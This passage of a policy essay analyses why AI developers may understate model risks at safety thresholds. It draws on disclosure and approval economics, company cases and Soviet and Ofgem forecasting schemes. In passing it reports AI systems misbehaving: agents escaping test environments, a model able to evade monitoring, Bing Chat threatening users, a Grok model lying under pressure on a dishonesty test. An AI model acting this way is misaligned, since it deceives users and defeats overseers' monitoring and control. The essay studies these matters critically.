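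Suppose that 100 developers have models whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 75 of them have run a decisive test. Those with results below about 67 publish them. The other 25 that tested stay silent, as do the 25 that never tested. The models of the silent developers that tested have an average risk of about 83, and the untested models have an average of 50, so a reviewer who reasons perfectly will estimate the risk of any silent developer's model at about 67. A developer with a result of 80 therefore looks safer by not publishing it. Even if 99 of the 100 had tested, those with results above about 91 would still look safer by staying silent, because the reviewer couldn't distinguish them from the one that hadn't tested.

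Developers have other ways to stop the unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make their products harder to understand. Silence also seems to hurt developers less in practice than in theory. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what had happened, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). If the public had assumed the worst, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to publish one.

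In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants played researchers who could choose their samples to win an evaluator's approval. These players manipulated the samples much as theory predicted, and always benefited from this ability. The evaluators departed significantly from the theory. This is only one laboratory game, but it suggests caution about relying on reviewers to be as sceptical as Milgrom's regulator.

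The lesson I would draw for a reviewer is a practical one: fix the list of tests in advance.

### Choosing not to test

A list helps because a developer can also avoid bad news by never looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish both kinds of result, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test. Consumers then learn everything that firms know, but firms know less, so either rule can be better for society.

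A gate can make this problem much worse or remove it, depending on how it treats untested models. Suppose release is worth $500 million, a trial costs $5 million, and there is a 20% chance of a result that would block the release. If the reviewer allows untested models through, a developer that must disclose its results expects $395 million if it runs the trial and $500 million if it doesn't, so it skips the trial. If the reviewer refuses untested models, the developer expects $395 million with the trial and nothing without it, so it runs the trial. The same reasoning may help explain why companies have skipped human uplift trials on their flagship models.

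Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control what firms test. In practice its control is incomplete. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by requiring a hacking test without specifying how much computing time the model should get.

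Economists disagree about how serious this worry is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that this ideal result disappears if owners already know more about their assets before they investigate. That condition fits AI developers better, since they have watched a model throughout its training and can often guess which tests will go badly.

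The result is different under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers then don't need to know the risk because they will receive compensation, and the two disclosure rules work equally well. This result is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because compensation can't restore thousands of lives and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

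### What a high estimate costs

How much a high risk estimate hurts a developer depends on the kind of gate. Under a pure disclosure rule, a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model the next day. Under an internal approval rule, the executives who decide often want the release themselves, and at OpenAI they can reject their safety advisers' recommendation. Staff don't need to understate the risk to executives who are willing to release the model anyway, but they may still feel pressure to make the decision look easy, especially if the board, the public or a court might read the report later. Approval depends most on the report when a government decides, so the rule with the most power to stop a dangerous model also gives the developer the most reason to understate its risk.

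Drug reviews give a sense of how long government approval of an AI model might take. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, reports that the median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months is about twelve times the 27 days between OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and its release. *Certified Safe* expects an AI regulator to start with few models and plan each review early, which should shorten reviews, but it calls the burden of regulation a "deep challenge". Each month cut from a review without weakening the checks also reduces V.

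Competition can discourage laboratories from disclosing risks even without a gate. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability and can warn those who would defend against it. The warning also gives rivals a clue to how far the laboratory's research has come, so a rival may bring forward its next investment. This hurts advanced laboratories most, and they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but each one becomes more likely to prompt a rival to invest sooner. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce that risk.

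Confidentiality only helps if developers trust it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists reasons why companies may not share test results with governments, including fear that leaks could expose trade secrets and embarrass them.

### When developers gain by exaggerating

Developers also want customers and investors to think their models are powerful. Let M be the business that a developer would lose by making its model look weaker. Understating then pays only if V is greater than M + qF. If a high hacking score would delay a release at a cost of $500 million but win $600 million in security contracts, the developer will report the score and may be tempted to inflate it.

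This restrains understatement only if customers will pay for the dangerous ability. Companies pay for help finding software flaws, but hardly any legitimate customer wants a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The reviewer and the customers also have to see the same claims, because a developer that reports to a regulator in confidence can understate the ability there while advertising it to customers.

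The consequences of crossing the threshold also have to be modest. OpenAI released Astra within days of classing it as Critical. Announcing that a model can break into hardened systems may attract companies that want to test their own defences. None of this shows that OpenAI exaggerated, but it makes the company's candour about Astra weak evidence of how a developer would behave if the same admission stopped a release altogether.

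The two incentives may offset each other, but only in claims about a model's ability. Risk also depends on safeguards, and a developer pleases both audiences by overstating how well those work. It can therefore advertise the same model as both very powerful and very safe in one document.

Below a threshold, the commercial incentive adds to the bunching. Developers with mediocre models want them to look better, which the gate doesn't penalize as long as they stay under the line, and developers with dangerous models want to get back under it, so both end up just below. Either kind of developer would want to use OpenAI's "on the cusp" wording about biological threats, but so would an honest developer whose model really was near the line.

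A developer's desire to impress also makes its admissions of danger harder to interpret. A reviewer can normally believe a developer that admits to a serious danger, because the admission goes against its interests. If seeming dangerous helps sell a model, the reviewer can no longer assume that the admission goes against the developer's interests.

### What economic models of approval recommend

Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem, since the company that wants approval runs and pays for the trials. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that gains from approval whether or not its product is good, and a regulator that gains only if it is. The company pays for the research and can stop at any time. Each result changes their shared estimate of the chance that the product is good.

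Suppose that approving a safe AI model is worth 1 to the regulator and approving an unsafe one is worth −9. The regulator breaks even when it is 90% confident that the model is safe. If the company can apply only once and the regulator can't ask for more evidence, the company stops its research as soon as confidence reaches 90%, so its applications bunch at that threshold. Take 100 models, of which 60 are safe, and assume that research costs almost nothing. The company will win approval for about 67 of them, all 60 safe ones and about seven unsafe ones. The harm from the unsafe models cancels the benefit from the safe ones, so even though the company never lied, the regulator does no better than if it had refused them all.

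A regulator that can send the company back for more research will demand more than 90%. But a higher standard is more expensive to meet, so the company gives up sooner on doubtful products, and some good ones never get approval. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that the regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would set case by case. If research and delay cost nothing, a committed regulator never approves a bad product or turns away a good one. If they cost enough, society can do better by letting the company choose when to apply.

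It isn't obvious how strict a regulator of AI should be. Automated tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, which favours strictness, but developers lose a lot from delay. If an unsafe release were 999 times as bad as a safe one is good, the regulator would need to be 99.9% confident that a model was safe for the expected benefit of approving it to match the expected harm. Current tests can rarely justify that much confidence.

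The regulator also has to consider how much the applicant stands to gain. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator who ignores the profit motive can be exploited. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, release is worth $500 million, and the test costs $10 million, a developer that knows its model is unsafe still expects to make $15 million by submitting it. A false-pass rate that would be acceptable in a university laboratory can therefore encourage developers to submit unsafe models when release is worth this much.

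A mistaken approval can be less serious if the regulator has the power to withdraw the product. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, studies products that the regulator keeps learning about after release and can withdraw once enough bad news has accumulated. Withdrawal would suit a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall all the copies.

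*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) models a regulator who can change the approval standard as results come in. The best rule starts with a fixed standard and lowers it whenever the company is about to give up, just enough to keep it testing. As a result, products approved after long research are more likely to be bad. This rule makes sense for drugs because a company that stops testing gets no approval. Where a developer may release an untested AI model, it can stop testing and still release, so lowering the standard would only reward it for threatening to stop testing.

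McClellan's other proposal, a fast track, is more promising for AI. A company that says it is confident faces a lower standard at first, but if early results are bad, the standard rises above its starting level. A company with private doubts thinks bad results are more likely, so it has less to gain by feigning confidence. The regulator can therefore get an honest opinion without payments or fines. For this to work, the regulator must see every result, which McClellan thinks is reasonable for drugs because companies can be required to register their trials beforehand. The scheme would fail if a developer could run its tests in private and register only those it had already passed.

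## What AI companies have done at their own thresholds

If the theory is right, a developer should feel the most pressure to understate a risk when an honest estimate would force it to stop work. Holden Karnofsky has described feeling this pressure at Anthropic. He helped METR devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy released in February 2026. Gallagher considers Karnofsky's explanation of the change the most revealing account of why companies' safety commitments fail.

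### Pressure inside Anthropic

Anthropic's old policy required specific safeguards at each capability threshold before the company could continue. The next thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. As most people read the policy, a model that reached these thresholds would need protection from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

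Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's admission of pressure is fairly strong evidence, because he advised on these decisions and was describing his own employer. But he wasn't neutral, since he had argued for about a year that Anthropic should drop its implied commitment to pause, and the pressure was one of his main reasons. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion are badly placed to judge it. METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report gives him some support, because METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it criticised the staff survey.

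The pressure can affect risk assessments without anyone lying, because the evidence is often unclear. Karnofsky describes a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince outsiders that it is high, and he expects to be in that gap for a long time. An honest team there could defend either answer. If one answer means business as usual and the other means a pause that could last years, the consequences will probably sometimes influence the choice.

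Anthropic responded to the pressure by dropping its commitment to pause. Its new policy relies on regular risk reports instead. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the old policy, which also made allowance for competitors without similar commitments, but that people had come to see the commitments as hard ones. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

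### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic had behaved differently at a lower threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of its old policy. These are meant to stop the model from helping novices make chemical or biological weapons and to make it harder to steal. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It hadn't shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, and more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial among other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

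Anthropic was in doubt and decided against its commercial interest, and the decision was expensive. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same checks. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, to make the model's weights harder to steal.

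None of this stopped the release. Anthropic could use the classifiers as a safeguard because its researchers had already developed them, largely in response to the policy's pressure to resist jailbreaks. The security requirement was also open to interpretation. Some employees thought it required protection against sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the new network limits. It is easier for a company to admit crossing a threshold when it can meet the requirements that follow.

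Three months before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 without ASL-3 safeguards, although it wrote that one set of biology questions could no longer rule out danger. A sceptic might ask whether it should have applied the safeguards then. One test isn't enough to answer that, and Opus 4 was a more capable model. But outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic acted because the danger had grown or because the safeguards were ready.

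### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's declaration about GPT-6 Astra disrupted the company's work much more. On August 7, soon after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

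Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail about the delays and the extra computing power required. On August 18 the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of smaller jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

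OpenAI's testing of Astra also suggests that it wanted an accurate answer. In the browser test, its experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They could have dismissed the result, but OpenAI reports in the system card that they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

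OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it had evidence it could have used to justify the lower rating, High. One route to the Critical level requires a model to break into "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not many. It could also have cited tests by Irregular, an outside security company that gave Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's choice is the best evidence so far that a developer will sometimes interpret an ambiguous threshold against its own interest.

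OpenAI also had safeguards that allowed it to sell the model. Without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be attacked. With access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The company could therefore admit that the model was extremely dangerous while keeping most of the dangerous ability from ordinary customers. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

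The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not complete the tests of whether it could do so while acting as an agent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended release despite such uncertainties, and the company's leaders agreed that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI gave Astra lower ratings in other areas, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The biology rating is a useful comparison because OpenAI was still considering which safeguards a Critical model would need, so any pressure to report a lower risk when safeguards are lacking should appear in that rating. OpenAI had also just replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level with three new ones, and had set provisional thresholds for them after consulting outside experts.

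The results give little reason for suspicion. Astra's best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and 0.45 against 0.75 on a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Somewhat stricter thresholds would have made no difference. Astra came closer to the threshold on the one test that OpenAI kept, with 0.528 against 0.600, but that was about the same as Sol's 0.529. Still, OpenAI chose the tests, set the thresholds and gave the rating, so an outside reviewer would have good reason to want the thresholds fixed before testing began.

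### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest conflict between a company's rule and its conduct is the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which broke the limit on dishonesty that xAI (2025) had just adopted. The limit applies to a model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a test that compares the model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

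xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 71.9% for the model, against a limit of 50%. The company said this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The card does not mention the limit or explain why it shouldn't apply. xAI also acknowledges in the card that customers can use the model for general chat, and gives that as a reason for running most of the same tests as for Grok 4. The company could easily have written an exemption for coding models into the framework a week earlier.

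xAI did publish the score, however, so it did not understate the test result. It ignored the rule instead. This is less puzzling than it looks, because a bad score costs a company little if nobody will enforce the consequence.

Two later models had rates just under xAI's limit of 50% when they reasoned before answering. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning and 63% without it, and xAI's limit didn't specify which figure counted. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. The scores of 47% and 49% look like the bunching that theory predicts, but two scores are weak evidence of a pattern. xAI may simply have trained its models until they passed.

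Passing the MASK test might not have made xAI's models much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. Later scores may also be hard to compare with the original limit, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a modified version of the test.

### Changing or avoiding the reviewer

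A company can also affect an estimate by reorganising the people who make it. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding. According to the Financial Times, the team's work was given to senior staff in existing teams at the end of July 2026, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the division of work by subject is not in dispute and that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

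Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. That could matter for a danger that combines several abilities, though Jain may be able to bring the findings together. OpenAI still warned about Astra roughly a week after the reorganisation. The new arrangement would be more troubling if it made risk assessors answer to people responsible for shipping products, but the reporting doesn't establish that they do.

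A developer can avoid an unwelcome risk estimate by not consulting the reviewer. Mira Murati alleged in testimony that Sam Altman falsely claimed to have legal clearance to skip OpenAI's safety board. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has also said that some releases bypassed a safety board the company shared with Microsoft. Toner voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, so she is not a neutral witness. She also left before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, so her account concerns an older process. But better risk estimates can't fix the problem she describes if models are never submitted for review.

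### Why some thresholds get declared

Karnofsky's account may explain these cases. It suggests that companies declare a threshold crossed when they can build the safeguards it requires, but feel pressure not to when doing so would mean a halt. In the earlier model, V, the value of avoiding the consequences of an honest report, is small when a company can build the safeguards and very large when it can't.

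| Case | Consequence of crossing | Within the company's reach? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Classifiers and tighter security | Yes | Applied them as a precaution |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | No release | Only by changing the model | Published the score and released the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Safeguards against misuse and against the model's own aims | Partly | Declared it High, but read the second requirement narrowly |
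| Anthropic's next thresholds (until February 2026) | In effect, a long pause | No | Dropped the commitment to pause |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (August–September 2026) | Strong safeguards, even during development | Yes, within weeks | Declared it Critical, slowed work, then released it |

The pattern fits, but the xAI case and Anthropic's change of policy suggest that a company is under pressure to understate risk only if it expects to obey the rule. A company that can ignore or rewrite the rule can report its estimate honestly and still release the model. Its honesty is therefore weak evidence of what it would report to a regulator that could block the release.

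In hindsight, it is also too easy to conclude that a safeguard was within reach. When OpenAI issued its warning on August 7, it couldn't have known that it would be ready to release Astra in 27 days, but it knew that it already had much of what it needed. It had built several layers of protection for earlier models and had begun to secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Declaring Astra potentially Critical therefore required less additional work than the full list of precautions suggests.

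Clearer evidence is a simpler explanation for the Astra rating. It is hard to deny that a model can attack hardened software after seeing it break into a current browser. But this doesn't explain Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, because the evidence was ambiguous then and still was nine months later. Anthropic is the most useful comparison because the company and much of its culture are the same in both situations. It took the cautious view in one uncertain case, where the consequences were manageable. At the higher thresholds, where they weren't, one of its own advisers felt pressure to be less cautious. The comparison would be stronger with a known case in which Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

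The Hugging Face break-in could explain OpenAI's caution just as well. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company had not been running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. A company that has just made such a mistake in public has a strong reason to avoid another, because outsiders are watching more closely and a second failure would be harder to excuse. Both the probability of detection and the penalty are therefore higher. This can't be the full explanation for companies' caution, since no comparable break-in preceded Anthropic's decision in May 2025.

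OpenAI may also have gained from advertising Astra's power, and it gave its first warning to Axios before publishing it. But a company that wanted only publicity could have announced record scores and kept the lower rating, without holding up its largest training run. Commercial motives explain the case of Opus 4 even less well, because the model's dangerous ability had hardly any legitimate market and its safeguards annoyed customers. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, but probably not enough to make a long pause attractive.

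These explanations could all be true, and two clear declarations are too few to separate their effects. Each explanation would have made a declaration more likely for Astra, because the evidence was strong, the incident was recent, the ability was marketable and the safeguards were close to ready. A better test would be a model with clear evidence of danger and no adequate safeguards. If its developer declared it over the threshold and stopped work for many months, Karnofsky's worry would look much less serious.

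The cases are also a poor sample, because they became known through company publications or critics who noticed a broken rule. If a company successfully understated a model's risk, outsiders would see an ordinary report and an apparently safe model. To measure how often that happens, outsiders would have to retest models that developers had placed below their thresholds. Still, the known cases show that companies don't always deny that their models are dangerous, since Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions when they could have argued for delay. A company's written limit also doesn't reliably stop a release, as xAI showed within a week.

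### Models without adequate safeguards

AI companies may soon face a better test of how they act at their own thresholds. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers had not found technical solutions. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely.

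The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the story can't establish how common these views are. But there were enough sources that the story is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few. The companies' published replies also didn't deny the main claim. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and cited a recent delay in training while it improved security.

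Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear concerns the same situation in which Karnofsky felt pressure, where an honest answer might mean stopping and nobody knows how to build the safeguards that would make stopping unnecessary. But they feared a future decision, so this is not evidence that anyone has understated a risk.

One option under discussion is to keep the most powerful models for internal use. A company that did this would lose sales, but it would not necessarily halt development, because it could still use the model for its own research. The important decision would become whether to use the model internally, and outsiders see much less of internal use than of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The risk estimates for these models will be the most informative yet, provided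 that someone outside the companies can check them.

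## Slack, and payment schedules that bring out honest estimates

A factory manager who can make 100 units a month tells head office to expect 80. Head office sets the target at 80, which the manager can meet easily or beat for a bonus. The hidden 20 units are slack, the gap between what someone can achieve and the lower target they got by understating their capacity.

An AI developer can gain slack in the same way, by understating a danger rather than an ability to produce. Suppose a developer's model needs monitoring like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, and the developer has enough computing power to do it, but a low risk estimate puts the model in a category that doesn't require it. The computing power the developer saves is slack. The factory's owners lose some output to slack, but here other people are exposed to a danger they don't know about.

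A safety buffer can look like slack because it also leaves a gap between two numbers, but the developer leaves this gap openly, between a model's measured ability and the level at which safeguards would fail. If a developer's safeguards work against models scoring up to 70 on some test, it might announce that it will stop at 60. Anyone can see the ten-point margin and argue about whether it is enough. A buffer also makes the developer act sooner, while slack lets it act later. But a buffer depends on accurate measurement. If weak testing gives a score of 55 to a model that could reach 75, there is no real margin, because the model can already exceed the level its safeguards were built for.

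Accounting researchers have studied slack in the laboratory, usually by letting participants influence their own production targets. Young (1985), in *Participative Budgeting*, examined how slack depends on private information and risk aversion. *Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992) describes the results of Young's experiment and a later one by William Waller as preliminary evidence that risk-averse workers create more slack. An easy target protects a worker against a bad month, so a worker may want some slack as insurance, without being lazy or greedy.

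Later studies found that participants tend to take less slack than pure self-interest would predict, apparently because they care about honesty and their reputation. When experimenters gave managers the power to reject a worker's budget, slack fell by about half. The power to refuse can therefore reduce understatement, at least when the reviewer can recognise an implausible number, which a reviewer of AI models often can't do.

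### Paying for an accurate forecast

Another remedy is a truth-inducing schedule, a rule for payments or penalties under which an accurate estimate is the reporter's best choice. The Soviet Union began introducing one for its factories in 1971, and Weitzman (1976) explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* why it should produce honest forecasts.

Under the old system, planners set a target and a bonus for meeting it, so managers had good reason to understate what their factories could produce. The new system let each manager choose the target and paid a larger bonus for a more ambitious one. In a simplified version, the factory earns a rate b for each unit it forecasts and a lower rate a for each unit it makes beyond the forecast, and it loses a higher rate c for each unit it falls short.

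Let a, b and c be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose the factory will make 100 units. If the manager forecasts 80, the factory earns 32 for the forecast and 4 for the extra 20 units, or 36 in total. A forecast of 100 earns 40. A forecast of 120 earns 48 but loses 12 for the shortfall, leaving 36. Up to 100, each additional unit in the forecast earns 0.4 instead of 0.2. Beyond 100, each one earns 0.4 but loses 0.6, a net loss of 0.2. The factory therefore earns the most when the manager forecasts accurately, and planners don't need to know the factory's capacity to get an accurate forecast.

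This works for any rates in that order. Soviet rules required a to be at least 30% below b, and c to be at least 30% above b. Weitzman recommended setting b at the value to society of a unit that others can plan on, a at the value of an unexpected extra unit, and c at the cost of an unexpected shortage. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had analysed the rates this way.

A manager who isn't sure how much the factory can make will choose a forecast that the factory has a (c − b)/(c − a) chance of meeting, which is 50% with the rates above. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, the manager forecasts 100. Raising c to 1.0 raises the chance to 75% and lowers the forecast to 90. The manager therefore reports a quantile, a level that output has a given chance of exceeding, and the planners choose which quantile by setting the rates.

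Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding it. His analysis leaves out managers' fear that a good year will bring a harder target later. The scheme eased that fear by fixing its terms for five years, but didn't remove it.

Laboratory tests suggest that such schedules work for some people. In 1988 Chee Chow, Jean Cooper and Waller varied the pay scheme and whether only the workers knew how much they could produce. A truth-inducing scheme reduced slack when only the workers knew. In another experiment published that year, Waller found that such a scheme reduced slack among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones. Weitzman's theory predicts such a difference, because a manager who dislikes risk will choose a more cautious target than the rates alone imply.

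### A fee on forecast incidents

A regulator could turn the bonus into a fee. Each year a developer would forecast how many incidents of a certain kind its model will cause, such as cases in which an outside auditor confirms that the model gave an attacker working help. The developer would pay $0.4 million for each incident it forecast and $0.6 million for each one beyond the forecast. It would get back $0.2 million for each forecast incident that didn't happen.

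Suppose 100 incidents occur. A developer that forecast 80 pays $32 million for the forecast and $12 million for the 20 extra incidents, or $44 million in total. One that forecast 100 pays $40 million. One that forecast 120 pays $48 million and gets $4 million back, so it also pays $44 million in total. A developer therefore pays least by forecasting honestly, and the fee also gives every developer a reason to prevent incidents.

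The regulator can encourage a cautious forecast by raising the charge for unforecast incidents. If the charge is $4.2 million per incident, the cheapest forecast is the number that the developer thinks it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Bank regulators ask banks for a similar number and demand more capital from those whose losses exceed it too often. Risk aversion also helps the regulator, because a risk-averse developer forecasts too many incidents to avoid a large surprise bill, whereas a risk-averse factory manager forecasts too little output.

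The main weakness is that the fee depends on counting incidents, and a developer can lower the count by hiding incidents as well as by preventing them. Soviet planners could count tractors, but an AI regulator would need its own access to the model's usage records, or auditors who have it, to count incidents.

### Ofgem's experience with British energy networks

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a payment schedule similar to Weitzman's for over a decade. The companies that run gas pipes and electricity cables face little competition, so Ofgem limits what they can charge customers. It bases the limit partly on the companies' own cost forecasts, which gives them a reason to overstate their costs. From 2004, Ofgem tried to correct this with a scheme called the Information Quality Incentive.

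*British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the UK's competition authority, gives the clearest account of Ofgem's payment schedule. Ofgem first estimated what an efficient company would spend. It then set the company's allowance as a weighted average of its own estimate (75%) and the company's forecast (25%). A company that spent less than its allowance kept a share of the difference, and one that spent more bore a share of the excess. This share was larger for companies whose forecasts were lower relative to Ofgem's estimate. Finally, Ofgem added an upfront reward or penalty that also depended on the forecast.

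The ruling shows the effect on an electricity company that Ofgem thinks should spend £100 million and that does spend £100 million:

| Company's forecast (£ million) | Gain before the upfront payment | Upfront reward or penalty | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

Without the upfront payment, the company would do best by forecasting £130 million. Its allowance would rise to £107.5 million, and it would keep 45% of the £7.5 million it didn't spend. The upfront payment more than cancels that gain, so the honest forecast pays best.

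In practice, companies still overestimate their spending. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) compared forecasts with expected spending in the price controls that began in 2013 and found overestimates of up to 23%. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap might reflect real savings the companies found later, but it also found that the penalty for exaggerating was very small. Under the gas distribution version of the scheme, a company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million received £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been accurate.

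The scheme's deeper problem was that Ofgem's own estimate depended partly on what the companies told it. Suppose the company in the table forecasts £110 million, which leads Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £105 million. The company's forecast is now less than 5% above Ofgem's estimate, and its spending looks efficient. It gains about £4.6 million, compared with £1.7 million if it had forecast honestly. Penalising companies for forecasting above a benchmark fails if they can raise the benchmark by exaggerating.

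Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gave this lack of independence as the most important reason for dropping the scheme in gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution. Ofgem also called the scheme complex and often misunderstood. Some companies replied that it would have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their plans, and one thought it had still been better than no incentive. That claim is hard to test because there is no record of what the same companies would have forecast without the scheme.

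Ofgem had also changed the terms partway through its electricity distribution review. It had planned to give no reward to a company whose forecast matched Ofgem's estimate. After the companies submitted their plans, it moved the break-even point to 2.9% above the estimate, at a cost to consumers of about £290 million. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed, arguing that companies would now expect leniency for inflated forecasts. Ofgem replied that it had made late cuts to its own cost estimates, and that without the change no company still under review would have received the rewards Ofgem had promised for good information. A schedule brings out honest forecasts only if companies trust the regulator to keep to it. Weitzman had noted that Soviet authorities sometimes defeated the purpose of incentive schemes by adjusting them to even out bonuses between factories.

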